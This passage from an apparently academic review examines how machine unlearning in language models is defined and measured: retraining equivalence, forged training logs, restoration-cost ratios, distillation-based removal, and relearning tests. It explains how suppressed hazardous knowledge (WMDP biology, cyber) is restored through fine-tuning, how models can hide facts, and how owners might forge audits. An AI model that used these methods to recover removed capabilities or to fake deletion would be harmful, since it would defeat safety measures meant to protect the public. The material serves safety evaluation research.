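Maini and colleagues tried four simple unlearning methods to make a model forget two authors, and the test distinguished every resulting model from a retrained one (p < 0.05). *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a p-value of 0.99 on the same task. But the task has only 40 questions about the two authors, so the test can detect only large differences. Even with larger samples, it can miss substantial differences between models. When Maini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 on the same authors and tested both on them, the p-value was 0.90, although the two models differ in design and pretraining.

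TOFU also simplifies how randomness in training is handled. The definition compares distributions over many training runs, and a 2023 unlearning competition required more than 500 copies of each model to estimate them. Maini and colleagues judged that this would take too much compute for language models, so TOFU uses one retrained model instead. According to Yoon and colleagues, several later papers don't compare with a retrained model at all, and use TOFU's questions only to check that the unlearned model no longer gives the right answers.

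*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares unlearned image classifiers with a population of retrained ones and finds that methods that look successful based on outputs often leave internal representations that differ from those of the retrained models. The difference was larger on images the model should have kept than on those it should have forgotten. Whether such a model counts as unlearned depends on whether one compares outputs or internal representations, and the approximate definition permits either.

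### Reaching the same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) raise a more basic objection in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. They argue that training with or without a given record can produce the same weights. Each training step changes the weights by the average of the updates computed from the examples in a batch, and quite different batches can have nearly the same average.

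An owner who has kept a log of the training run could therefore find every batch that contains a user's record and replace it in the log with another batch that would have moved the weights by almost the same amount. The new log describes a run that never used the record and ends at the same model. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and it would let the owner claim to have unlearned the record without changing the model.

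The proof relies on averaging. The larger a batch, the closer its average change is to the average over all possible data, so any two large batches move the weights in nearly the same way. Let σ² be the variance of the change from a single example and k the number of examples in a batch. The probability that a batch's change is more than a distance r from the overall average is at most σ²/(kr²). With σ² = 1, r = 0.01 and batches of 100 million examples, this bound is 1 in 10,000. For a single log of 1,000 steps, the theorem guarantees a chance of about 90% that a second dataset from the same source can reproduce every step to within 0.02. Smaller batches may reproduce steps much more closely than the theorem guarantees. In experiments on a small network that reads handwritten digits, batches of 1,000 reproduced single steps with errors of around one millionth.

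The general result assumes a forger who can choose the batch size and draw unlimited data from a source that never repeats an example. Then, for any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of some larger finite dataset that a completely different dataset can forge. Thudi and colleagues argue that the tolerance can't be zero because computers round their calculations slightly differently. They conclude that unlearning is not well defined as a property of weights or training logs, and that an owner can only claim to have run a particular procedure under outside scrutiny. The theorem proves that forgeable datasets exist, but not that an owner can forge away any given record from the dataset they have.

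Later work casts doubt on how easy this would be in practice. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the rounding noise that an auditor would have to tolerate and found that existing forgeries often produce errors several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor could detect them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves, under an assumption that rules out degenerate data, that a randomly drawn example has a vanishingly small chance of reproducing another's effect. Neither result makes it possible to determine the training data from the finished weights.

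These objections weaken the retraining definition less than Thudi and colleagues suggest, because it fixes the training procedure in advance, including how the program draws its batches. A forged log describes a run that could have happened, but somebody picked its batches by hand. Thudi and colleagues point out that an owner could rig the sampling so that the whole distribution of models matches too, but that would be a different training procedure. The possibility of forgery does mean that nobody can prove from the weights alone that an owner deleted something.

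This problem is even less serious for dangerous capabilities. Whether a record influenced a model depends on the model's training history, which may not be recoverable from the weights. But what the model can do depends on its weights and on how much effort people put into elicitation. Two models with exactly the same weights are therefore equally dangerous, even if they were trained differently.

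### The order of training

Developers train a language model in stages, such as pretraining, instruction-following and safety fine-tuning, and the order of the stages affects the result. Many unlearning methods ignore this order. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) ask whether such a method can still match a retrained model. They say two models match if the average squared difference between their predictions on a set of test inputs stays below a chosen tolerance.

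The theorem is narrower than the title suggests, covering only linear regression with more weights than the data can determine. One model trains on dataset A and then on B, and the other on B and then on A, with a penalty at each stage for moving away from the previous stage's weights. Both then undergo gradient ascent, which changes the weights step by step to increase the error on the forget set. Yu and colleagues call this a local method because it uses only the forget set.

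If Δ₀ is the difference between the two models' weights before unlearning, the difference after t steps is

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, where M = (2η/n) XᵀX

Here I is the identity matrix, X holds the n inputs of the forget set, and η is the step size. In the directions that the forget set covers, each step stretches the difference. Once the number of steps t is large enough, the squared distance between the two models' predictions is at least a constant times (1 + ρ)²ᵗ, for some positive ρ. If ρ is 0.1, another 50 steps multiply this lower bound by almost 14,000. Two models that keep moving apart can't both stay near the same retrained model, so the method must fail for at least one of them.

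This result concerns long runs, but practitioners stop gradient ascent early because long runs ruin a language model. Yu and colleagues therefore tested short runs on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model several times on the same four datasets (instructions, the TOFU authors, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests), putting the refusals at a different place in the order each time, and then unlearned the refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the refusals had come first and by 2.9 when they had come last. Across the models and three unlearning methods, the refusals were almost always slowest to unlearn when they had come last. In the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics scores could differ between orders by 20 percentage points or more.

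Training order also affected whether unlearning one phrasing of an answer suppressed another. In a further test, Yu and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-3B two phrasings of the same harmful answers and trained it to unlearn one of them. Only that phrasing became less likely under four of the six training orders, while both became less likely under the other two.

These experiments show that a model's training history affects what unlearning does to it. They are weaker evidence that matching a retrained model is impossible, because Yu and colleagues compared the unlearned models with each other and not with retrained ones. If order matters, the retrained models should differ by order too, so a model that learned its refusals first should perhaps be compared with a different retrained model than one that learned them last. This makes little difference to the theorem, since the models eventually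 move too far apart for both to stay near any fixed targets. In a short run, though, two unlearned models might differ simply because the retrained models they should match also differ.

Yu and colleagues' theorem also excludes methods that use the retain set, prepare for deletion during training, or have formal guarantees. It doesn't cover the CUT method from the WMDP study, which trains on retained text. Yu and colleagues conclude that a method can't ignore the training history, use only the forget set, and match retraining all at once. The definition still holds as long as it specifies the order of training as well as the data.

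### Capabilities without a forget set

For dangerous capabilities, the harder problem is defining F. No part of a training set corresponds to the ability to plan an attack, which draws on news reports, histories, novels, project management and ordinary reasoning about what people will do next. As with Spiderman, any list of documents to delete is likely to be too narrow or too broad.

Triantafillou and colleagues try to extend the retraining definition to behaviours. Let F* be the complete set of training examples that show the behaviour, of which F may be only a sample. Unlearning the behaviour then means matching a model trained on D∖F*. They acknowledge that developers often can't list F* in practice, and they restrict the definition to behaviours for which such a set makes sense. Their example of an ability that may fall outside it is detecting edges in images, which may arise from many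 different examples and have no natural set. Attack planning seems to be an ability of this kind, unlike recalling a phone number.

If F* is defined as whatever data a model must not see if it is to lack the capability, there may be several such sets. In the earlier example of Carlos and Susan, a model needed two documents to infer that Carlos would be in Philadelphia, so deleting either one blocks the inference. One comparison model could still state where Susan lives, the other could still state that Carlos is going to her house, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either model. A capability that combines hundreds of pieces of general knowledge could have very many comparison models, each with its own collateral damage.

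Even when F is chosen sensibly, a model retrained without it may still have the capability. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) cites experiments in which near-copies of the deleted examples preserved a model's behaviour after exact retraining, and it develops a theory of how retained data can support what was deleted. CommonCanvas, which learned Mickey Mouse from holiday snapshots, is a similar case. When the retrained model still has the capability, unlearning can fully meet the definition without changing anything a safety team cares about.

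Sometimes F is not in the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues note that researchers usually work on models that others pretrained on data the researchers can't inspect, and choose a forget set that looks representative. If none of F was in D, retraining without F just repeats the original training, so by this standard there is nothing to unlearn. A developer who controls pretraining can avoid this problem by filtering out a whole subject and comparing against the filtered model, but someone must still decide what the filter should remove.

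The definition does suit capabilities with a known and separate source. Yoon and colleagues discuss poisoned training data, where an attacker plants a backdoor by adding examples that make a model misbehave when it meets a certain trigger. If the developer has found all of the poisoned examples, they are the obvious choice for F, and a model retrained without them should ignore the trigger. The claim that the backdoor is gone then has a precise meaning, and anyone who has the resources to retrain the model can test it. In the experiments that Yoon and colleagues cite, current unlearning methods often failed even in this case.

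## Measuring the cost of restoring the capability

A developer who can't list the data behind a dangerous capability can still measure how hard it is to restore the capability. If the altered model relearns it almost at once, whatever produced it was probably still in the weights. If relearning takes as much effort as learning it the first time, it is hard to say in what sense the capability was still there. Some researchers therefore define removal by the effort needed to restore the capability. This definition depends on what a model can be made to do rather than on which data it saw.

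### A definition based on cost

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind hopes to prevent severe harm from very capable AI. It defines a capability as completely removed if restoring it would cost about as much as creating it in a model that never developed it.

The elicitation budget, which any claim that a capability is absent has to specify, here becomes the quantity to measure. Let C(M) be the restoration cost of a model M, meaning the smallest budget b at which some method in E(b) brings M to the success rate δ that counts as having the capability. DeepMind gives its definition in words, but it amounts to a ratio:

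restoration ratio = C(altered model) / C(comparison model)

A ratio near 1 meets DeepMind's standard, while a ratio near 0 means that the developer only suppressed the capability. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes an earlier index of this kind, the Anamnesis Index, which uses how many passes over the forgotten data a model needs to return to within a chosen margin of its original accuracy. Values near 1 indicate effective unlearning, and much lower values suggest that information remains in the model.

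The ratio can also exceed 1, because some methods deliberately make a model hard to fine-tune. Teaching the capability to such a model may take more training than teaching it to a model that never had it. This would count as a failure under the approximate retraining definition, since the altered model differs from a retrained one. A safety team would have no reason to mind, provided that the model is also hard to train with methods the developer didn't anticipate.

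DeepMind calls complete removal the gold standard but thinks methods that fall short of it are still useful. Anything that makes the capability harder to restore reduces risk, particularly when the developer keeps the weights private and users can only send requests to the model. The paper therefore groups all such methods under "capability suppression", whether or not they leave the capability in the weights.

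### What the ratio depends on

The amount of training needed to restore a capability depends on the target level of performance as well as the model, so evaluators have to set that level first. A model may return to 40% accuracy quickly but take far longer to reach 80%. If the target is so low that the comparison model reaches it with no training, the ratio of the first model's training to the comparison model's has a denominator of zero and is undefined.

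The training data matter just as much. A million tokens of well-chosen textbook passages will usually teach a model more virology than a million tokens of ordinary web text, and a dataset that contains the test questions lets the model memorise the answers.

The training method has to be the same for both models, and good enough to be a fair test. Almost any model will look robust if the attacker picks a poor learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the weights. Evaluators can only measure the cost of the lowest-cost method they have found, so each measured cost is an upper bound on the true one. The ratio of two upper bounds can be too high or too low. For example, it will be too high if evaluators search harder for an efficient way to teach the comparison model than for an efficient way to restore the altered one.

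There is no obvious point at which to stop searching for ways to restore a capability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that there will always be some further way to improve a model's performance at a task. It considers a rule of putting in more effort than an attacker would, but says this is probably too conservative and leaves open how much effort is appropriate.

The size and general ability of the comparison model may matter most. In an invented example, three networks of the same size learn from the same data to answer virology questions at a fixed level of accuracy. An untrained network needs 1 billion tokens. A filtered model, trained on everything except virology, needs 10 million. The altered model, which learned virology and then went through unlearning, needs 1 million.

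| Model | Tokens needed (invented) | Ratio to untrained network | Ratio to filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 1,000 million | 1 | 100 |
| Filtered model | 10 million | 0.01 | 1 |
| Altered model | 1 million | 0.001 | 0.1 |

The altered model's ratio is 0.001 against the untrained network and 0.1 against the filtered model. Even the filtered model, which never saw any virology, would fail against the untrained network, with a ratio of 0.01. The untrained network has to learn English and basic biology before it can learn about viruses, and most of its 1,000 million tokens go to that. DeepMind's wording fits either comparison, since neither the untrained network nor the filtered model ever developed the capability. The filtered model is the better comparison for judging a removal, because the developer wants to remove the virology and keep the English.

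Another reason to match general ability is that an unlearning method might damage the altered model's English. An attacker would then have to use tokens to repair it, which would raise the ratio even though the method had removed no more virology. A restoration ratio therefore means little unless the evaluators also report the damage to general ability.

Even a ratio of exactly 1 would not make the model in this example safe. Restoring the capability would then take 10 million tokens, which would not stop an attacker who has the data and can afford the training. The ratio measures how complete a removal is, but the remaining danger depends on the total amount of training needed to restore the capability. A complete removal therefore leaves the most danger when a filtered model can use what it already knows to learn the capability with little training.

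The denominator is also expensive to obtain. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes training a comparison model as infeasible at the scale of modern language models. Experimenters who want one have to use small models.

### Equal outputs, unequal costs

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained such models from scratch. (This is not the Lee who led the toxicity study.) In their language experiment, the capability to remove was Korean. The original model had about 100 million weights and was trained on 1 billion tokens each of English and Korean. The comparison model, which they call an oracle, had the same design but was trained only on the English. In their arithmetic experiment, with models of about 300 million weights, the original learned all four operations along with English text, and the comparison model learned only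 addition and subtraction.

Lee and colleagues began with an idealised form of unlearning based on distillation, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. They used the comparison model as the teacher for two students. One started from the original model's weights, so it could already process Korean or do multiplication, and the other started from random weights. They trained both students until the average difference between the students' probabilities and the teacher's, on text that included the material to forget, was close to zero.

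To try to restore the capability, they then trained each student and the comparison model for 500 steps on the forget set, about 8 million tokens in the language experiment and 2 million in the arithmetic one. They repeated this with ten learning rates and recorded the best result for the attacker at each point. The student that had started from the original weights relearned much faster than the comparison model, while the one that had started from random weights relearned at close to the comparison model's speed.

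These two students gave nearly the same outputs but had very different restoration costs. A method that adjusts a trained model's outputs is unlikely to match a retrained model more closely than the first student did, yet that student regained the capability quickly. Evaluators who compared only outputs would have passed it. The result is also relevant to the perfectly suppressed model that troubled Harding and Sharadin, because restoration cost can distinguish suppression from removal even when ordinary behaviour can't. However, a small average difference on the training text doesn't prove that the students agree on every input, so some prompt might have produced different outputs.

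Nobody who needs unlearning has a perfect comparison model to copy, so Lee and colleagues next used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They applied three unlearning methods to the original model:

- gradient difference, which increases the model's error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set;
- maximum entropy, which pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability on the forget set;
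- RMU, the method from the published version of the WMDP study.

They then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialised network of the same design. Restoring the capability was much harder in the students than in their teachers, and in some cases nearly as hard as in the filtered model.

The result depended on how well the teacher had unlearned. Before unlearning, the arithmetic model got about 87% of problems right, both on addition and subtraction and on multiplication and division. After unlearning with maximum entropy, it got 80% right on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. After unlearning with RMU, it got only 62% right on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% on multiplication and division, and its student resisted relearning less well.

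Distilling into a random network costs about as much as training a new one. To make this cheaper, Lee and colleagues damaged the unlearned model's weights instead of discarding them, then repaired the damage by distillation. They call the method UNDO. If θ stands for the unlearned weights and N for a set of random ones, the damaged weights are

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights) and β sets the size of the random part. The unlearned model then serves as the teacher until the damaged copy has recovered at least 95% of its wanted performance or has gone through the training data once.

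More damage made the model more robust but required more repair. For Korean, the gain grew roughly in proportion to the computation, while for arithmetic there was little benefit until α reached about 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of the filtered model with 60–80% of the computation needed for retraining, in addition to the computation already used for the original training run. It also needed labels on only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering requires a label on every document.

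Lee and colleagues measured robustness with a score that differs from the restoration ratio:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

Each P is a model's performance on the forget task after the same attack. In an invented example, an attack raises the unlearned model to 80% on multiplication, the filtered model to 50% and the UNDO model to 65%. The score is (65 − 80) / (50 − 80), or 0.5. This score compares the models' performance at a fixed attack budget, whereas the restoration ratio compares the budgets needed to reach a given performance. A model could score 0.5 and have a restoration ratio well above or below 0.5, depending on the shape of its learning curve.

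Korean and multiplication are convenient targets. Korean documents are easy to tell from English ones, and they made up half of the language model's training data, far more than virology's share of a real training set. The study's test on hazardous knowledge gave weaker results. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a published model with about 2 billion weights, then tried to restore its WMDP scores with seven kinds of attack. UNDO made the biology and cybersecurity questions harder to relearn, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, and other methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little repair, because the text they used for distillation equaled only 0.015% of Gemma's original training data. They also had no filtered version of Gemma for comparison, so they couldn't measure how close the result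 came to removal.

Bruce Lee, the study's first author, has since concluded more broadly that a capability is not a separate module that can be removed, because training produces weights that are useful for prediction and the same weights support many behaviours at once. Lee suspects that no method applied after training will both use little computation and withstand a determined attacker. On this view, a developer has to either keep the model from learning the capability or damage its weights enough to destroy the structure that supports it. Even heavy damage makes removal possible but does not guarantee it. Lee concedes that getting half of a filtered model's robustness currently takes a lot of computation, about 30% of the amount needed for retraining, and that suppression methods that use little computation may be enough for less severe risks.

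The experiments are good evidence that training a model on outputs can leave its old abilities easy to restore. They don't show that every other kind of intervention must fail. Lee and colleagues tested only a few methods on small models, and a single fact may depend on a much smaller part of a network than a language does.

Results from image generators are mixed. *UNO* (2025) gave unlearned models and a retrained comparison model brief training on a few examples of the forgotten class, then counted how many more of their images belonged to that class. Every unlearned model recovered less than the comparison model on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of celebrities. These figures come from a single attack run, but they suggest that a restoration ratio measured on one subject may not hold for another.

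### Retraining on some facts and testing others

The lack of comparison models had already led Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, to propose a test that does not need one. They point out that the time a model takes to relearn something means little unless one knows how long a model that never learned it would take. They instead retrain the model on some of the facts it was made to unlearn and test it on others.

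Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal for a single fact. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the training data would have been different, and so would the original model's weights. After successful unlearning, the weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning method. The condition is

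I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. It applies only to answers that nobody could work out from general knowledge. A model might exclude the year 1200 because it knows roughly when international bodies began, but choosing between 1948 and 1949 requires having learned the date.

Nobody can compute this quantity directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They collect facts chosen so that knowing some of them doesn't help in guessing the others, and split them at random into two sets, T and V. The developer unlearns both sets, and the evaluator then fine-tunes the model on T and tests it on V. If unlearning removed the facts in V from the model, training on T should not bring them back. If unlearning only trained the model not to output such facts, training on T may undo that for V as well.

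Deeb and Roger used four datasets: the years of major twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed, and randomly generated birthdays for invented people. Filtering left only 785 of the 3,260 WMDP questions, which shows how demanding the independence requirement is. Most of the experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They used plain text to make the model unlearn the facts, then retrained and tested it with multiple-choice questions, 628 for T and 157 for V.

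They calculated a recovery rate by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining. They tested gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. When unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%, every recovery rate was above 88%. Much stronger unlearning often failed to prevent recovery, even when it seriously damaged other abilities.

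Recovery rates are somewhat inflated because models can earn marks by guessing. If the original model scores 70% on four-option questions (an invented figure), a model with no knowledge would score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model gets back to about 62%, so it has still regained about 81% of the original's margin above chance.

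Deeb and Roger also checked the test on a model they knew was hiding facts. They taught it the invented birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, then did the unlearning only in the upper half, which left whatever the lower layers had stored in place. To make the hiding selective, they had the model keep other birthdays of the same kind. Its accuracy fell to 32% on the birthdays it was supposed to forget and stayed at 72% on those it was supposed to keep. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays brought accuracy on the rest of them back to 92%.

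The study tested methods available in 2024, and newer ones may do better. A low recovery rate would also be weaker evidence that the facts were removed than a high rate is that they remain. Deeb and Roger note that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on T might leave V hidden. The model would then pass the test with all the facts still in its weights.

### When the test may teach the answer

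A model that does well after fine-tuning may have learned from the fine-tuning itself rather than recovered hidden knowledge. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many tests can't distinguish the two. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of the 200 invented authors in TOFU, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Phi-1.5 predates TOFU, so it could not have had hidden knowledge of these authors. Its accuracy on questions outside the fine-tuning set still rose significantly. The questions evidently shared regularities that helped the model guess, and an evaluator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might conclude that unlearning had failed.

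Feng and colleagues extend the argument to prompts that a program has optimised to bring out unlearned knowledge. One such prompt, 100 tokens long, raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%. They estimate that specifying that many correct answers takes about 1,430 bits and that 100 tokens can carry about 1,500, so the answers might have come from the prompt itself. This shows only that the prompt could have held the answers. The program had worked from fewer than ten sample questions, so it had no direct access to the answers to the rest.

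Another experiment also supports the idea. Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the biology test until it had memorised much of the test, optimised a prompt on that model, and gave the prompt to a copy without this training. The copy's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prompt may have carried some of the memorised material, but it may also have helped the copy use information it already contained.

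Scores also depend on how the evaluator gets the answer from the model. With an optimised prompt, one unlearned model scored 53.9% when the evaluator took its most probable letter, and 26.3% when the model had to write the answer out. Fine-tuning could also restore accuracy on letters without restoring it on the text of the answers, particularly after unlearning by negative preference optimization. A claim about how hard a capability is to restore therefore has to specify both the test format and the level of performance. Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators limit and disclose how much information their tests put into a model, and report results in several formats.

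The objection is weak when very little information is added. Feng and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which a model unlearned with RMU scored 29.9% on the WMDP biology questions, then 62.4% after fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set. The original model scored 64.4%. Five examples that were not about the forgotten material can hardly have taught the model the answers to hundreds of biology questions, so it must have still had most of the knowledge before fine-tuning.

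When the fine-tuning set is larger, held-out facts and a comparison model can each help evaluators tell whether fine-tuning restored the answers or taught them. Deeb and Roger's design keeps the answers in V out of the training data, so fine-tuning can't teach them directly. It could still teach them indirectly, as Feng and colleagues found in TOFU, where learning about some invented people helped with questions about others. In that case, the same fine-tuning will also raise the comparison model's accuracy, and evaluators can see how much of the rise to discount. Deeb and Roger ran this control on the invented birthdays. A model that had never seen any of them reached at most 31.2% accuracy after retraining on T, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They could not run the control on real events, because Llama 3 had seen those in pretraining, so that test relies on their having chosen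 independent questions.

The measurement requires held-out facts as well as a comparison model. If the fine-tuning data include the test answers, both models may memorise them. They will then need similar amounts of fine-tuning, and the restoration ratio will be close to 1 however much knowledge the altered model had retained.

Skills are harder to test than facts. Deeb and Roger say that their method doesn't cover a capability such as coding, because nobody can divide coding into parts that don't help with one another. Training a model on some programs makes it better at writing others, whether or not it once had that skill. The same is true of Korean and multiplication in the distillation study. By Lee's account, the attack on the arithmetic models brought even the comparison model, which had never been trained on multiplication or division, to about 50% accuracy. Without that model, nobody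 could have told how much of an unlearned model's recovery was relearning rather than learning for the first time. Planning an attack or finding flaws in software is closer to coding than to recalling birthdays. To check whether a developer has removed such a capability, an evaluator will therefore need a comparison model of similar general ability, which may not exist for the largest models.

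## The argument that dangerous capabilities are built from general ones

Suppose a developer did have an ideal comparison model, which never trained on anything about a dangerous task but matches the original model in every other ability. Some critics of removal think that this model would be dangerous too. It would still know chemistry and programming and how to plan a project, and it could assemble the dangerous capability from those. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

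1. A dangerous capability consists of facts and skills, together with the ability to combine them.
2. Each of these facts and skills also has harmless uses that the developer wants to keep.
3. A capable model can combine the facts and skills it has, even in ways that never appeared in its training data.
4. Therefore, a model that keeps all its wanted abilities can still do the dangerous task.

The argument fails if the second premise has even one exception. If a necessary component has no harmless use worth keeping, the developer can delete it and leave the capability incomplete. The third premise also has to hold for the particular combination in question, with resources available to an attacker.

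Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that the model must lose something useful along with the dangerous capability, not that removal is undefined.

### Ordinary parts of dangerous capabilities

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, distinguish knowledge, which is usually localised, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge. They warn that a model made to unlearn a chemical synthesis or a type of cyberattack may rebuild that ability from harmless knowledge it kept. It might construct a security exploit from basic programming concepts, or find a way to make a harmful substance other than the one the developer deleted. Cooper and colleagues make the same point with their school chemistry example.

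The first premise is hard to deny, but it concerns what a task requires, not how a network stores the ability to do it. A network might do long multiplication with weights that serve no other purpose, even though anyone who can add can work out a product. Deleting those weights would remove the stored skill. Whether the model could then multiply by repeated addition is a question for the third premise.

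The second premise is true of much dangerous knowledge. Programmers who write secure code need to know how attackers break insecure code, and doctors who treat poisoning need to know what poisons do to the body. Barez and colleagues add that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws might fail to recognise and avoid similar flaws elsewhere. Even the ability to follow instructions accurately is dual-use. But the argument holds only if this is true of every component, and these examples show only that it is common.

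The paper is a review and reports no experiment in which a model rebuilt a dangerous capability. It says that models "may" do this, and whether they do depends largely on how well they combine what they know.

### Forgetting a fact that follows from others

A harmless example shows what the argument would require of a developer. Suppose a model knows two statements:

- A: Mia's bicycle is in the same shed as Tom's.
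- B: Tom's bicycle is in the blue shed.

It follows that Mia's bicycle is in the blue shed (C). Deleting only C achieves little, because a model that can reason will infer it again from A and B. The developer has to delete A or B, or prevent the inference. Disabling inference altogether would ruin the model. Disabling it only for A and B would require the model to reason normally about every other bicycle, and training is unlikely to produce such a narrow exception. Networks tend to learn simple rules, so the exception would probably either fail when a user rewords the question or spread to other inferences.

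Now suppose the model knows two more statements:

- D: Mia's bicycle has a yellow tag.
- E: All bicycles with yellow tags are in the blue shed.

D and E also imply C, so the developer has to delete one statement from each pair. There are four minimal choices: A and D, A and E, B and D, or B and E. Deleting A and D removes two facts about Mia's bicycle. Deleting B and E removes the location of Tom's bicycle and the rule for all the yellow-tagged ones. With ten separate derivations of three statements each, there would be 3¹⁰ minimal choices, or 59,049. The developer also has to find every derivation, because C can be recovered from any that is missed.

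Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, define this kind of removal formally. Let K be the facts that a model knows, U the facts that an unlearning method deletes and R a set of inference rules. The deductive closure Ω(K∖U, R) contains the remaining facts and everything that the rules can derive from them, in one step or many. The method has "deeply" unlearned a fact k if

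k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R)

So removing a fact is well defined, given the rules and the facts the model knows. As with Carlos and Susan, though, the definition doesn't determine which minimal set to delete.

Wu and colleagues tested existing unlearning methods on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people. One of their 48 rules is that if Camila's husband is Wyatt's father, then Wyatt is Camila's child, though real families have exceptions. For more than half of the facts, a search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts to delete, and deeply unlearning one fact could require deleting more than ten.

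They then ran four unlearning methods on four models to remove 55 target facts, one at a time. When a method deleted at least 80% of some minimal set, even the best combination of method and model lost 23% of the other facts. Most of the damage was to closely related facts. In the two larger models, gradient ascent kept over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. The methods trained only on the target fact, without a list of supporting facts to delete, so their failure doesn't show that a better-informed method would fail.

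Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, supplied such a list. They chose 100 target facts from the Harry Potter books for each of two models. One is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which a model can infer from their having the same parents. Their method searches the model for chains of facts that support each target and uses a language model to check the chains. It then finds the minimum cut, which is the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose deletion breaks every chain. Each fact's weight is the model's confidence in it, which is a rough substitute for usefulness because a model can be certain of a useless fact.

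They scored how thoroughly each method broke the supporting chains, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (every chain broken). The table gives the results for gradient ascent on Gemma4-31B. "Nearby answers" is the share of related facts for which the model's answer did not change.

| What the model had to unlearn | Chains broken | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100% | 0.814 |
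| Targets only | 0.552 | 88.8% | 0.740 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.000 | 0% | 0 |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.690 | 90.5% | 0.698 |

Deleting every supporting fact severely damaged the model. The minimum cut did much less damage but left many chains at least partly intact. On Qwen3.5-27B, it broke chains more thoroughly, scoring 0.926, but changed about a quarter of the nearby answers. Results also got worse with more targets, and on Qwen the average score over five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have missed more of the chains for the additional targets.

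These experiments support a moderate version of the argument. Connected facts are hard to remove, but how hard depends heavily on which supporting facts the developer deletes. Both studies measured whether the supporting facts remained, not whether the model would combine them.

### What a model can derive within a budget

The deductive closure includes everything that follows from a set of facts, however long the derivation, and it treats the model as certain of each fact. Real models are less certain, especially about obscure people and specialised subjects. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) therefore consider the model's confidence in related facts when judging whether it could still infer the target. They warn that ignoring differences in confidence can make unlearning look more effective than it is.

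The length of a derivation matters too. Write Der(K, b) for the set of statements that a model with knowledge K can derive reliably using at most b tokens of written reasoning. The model can always stop early, so for any two budgets with b₁ < b₂,

Der(K, b₁) ⊆ Der(K, b₂)

As the budget increases, the set can grow but never shrink. If the model needs 30 tokens to work out where Mia's bicycle is, C enters the set only when the budget reaches 30. A provider could therefore undo a removal without changing any weights by raising the limit on reasoning, and a user could do so by asking the model to think step by step. The elicitation budget in a removal claim should cover written reasoning for this reason.

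For example, in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born. This is called a two-hop question because answering it takes two facts. The training data contained 693 pairs of linked facts. For 450 of them, it also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn the type of problem. The test used the other 243 pairs.

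The models had learned the individual facts and answered the two-hop questions well when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The weights were the same in both conditions, so an evaluator who allowed no written reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the models could not connect these facts.

Balesni and colleagues tried to make the models combine the facts without written reasoning. A network processes text one layer after another, so it can use the first fact to look up the second only if it stores the first in an earlier layer. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, they trained the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second into layers 12 to 24, but performance stayed near chance. Models often succeeded, however, when they had learned one of the two facts in pretraining, or when both facts had appeared in the same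 training document or in the prompt. A filter that leaves related facts together may therefore make them easier to combine.

### How well models combine what they have learned

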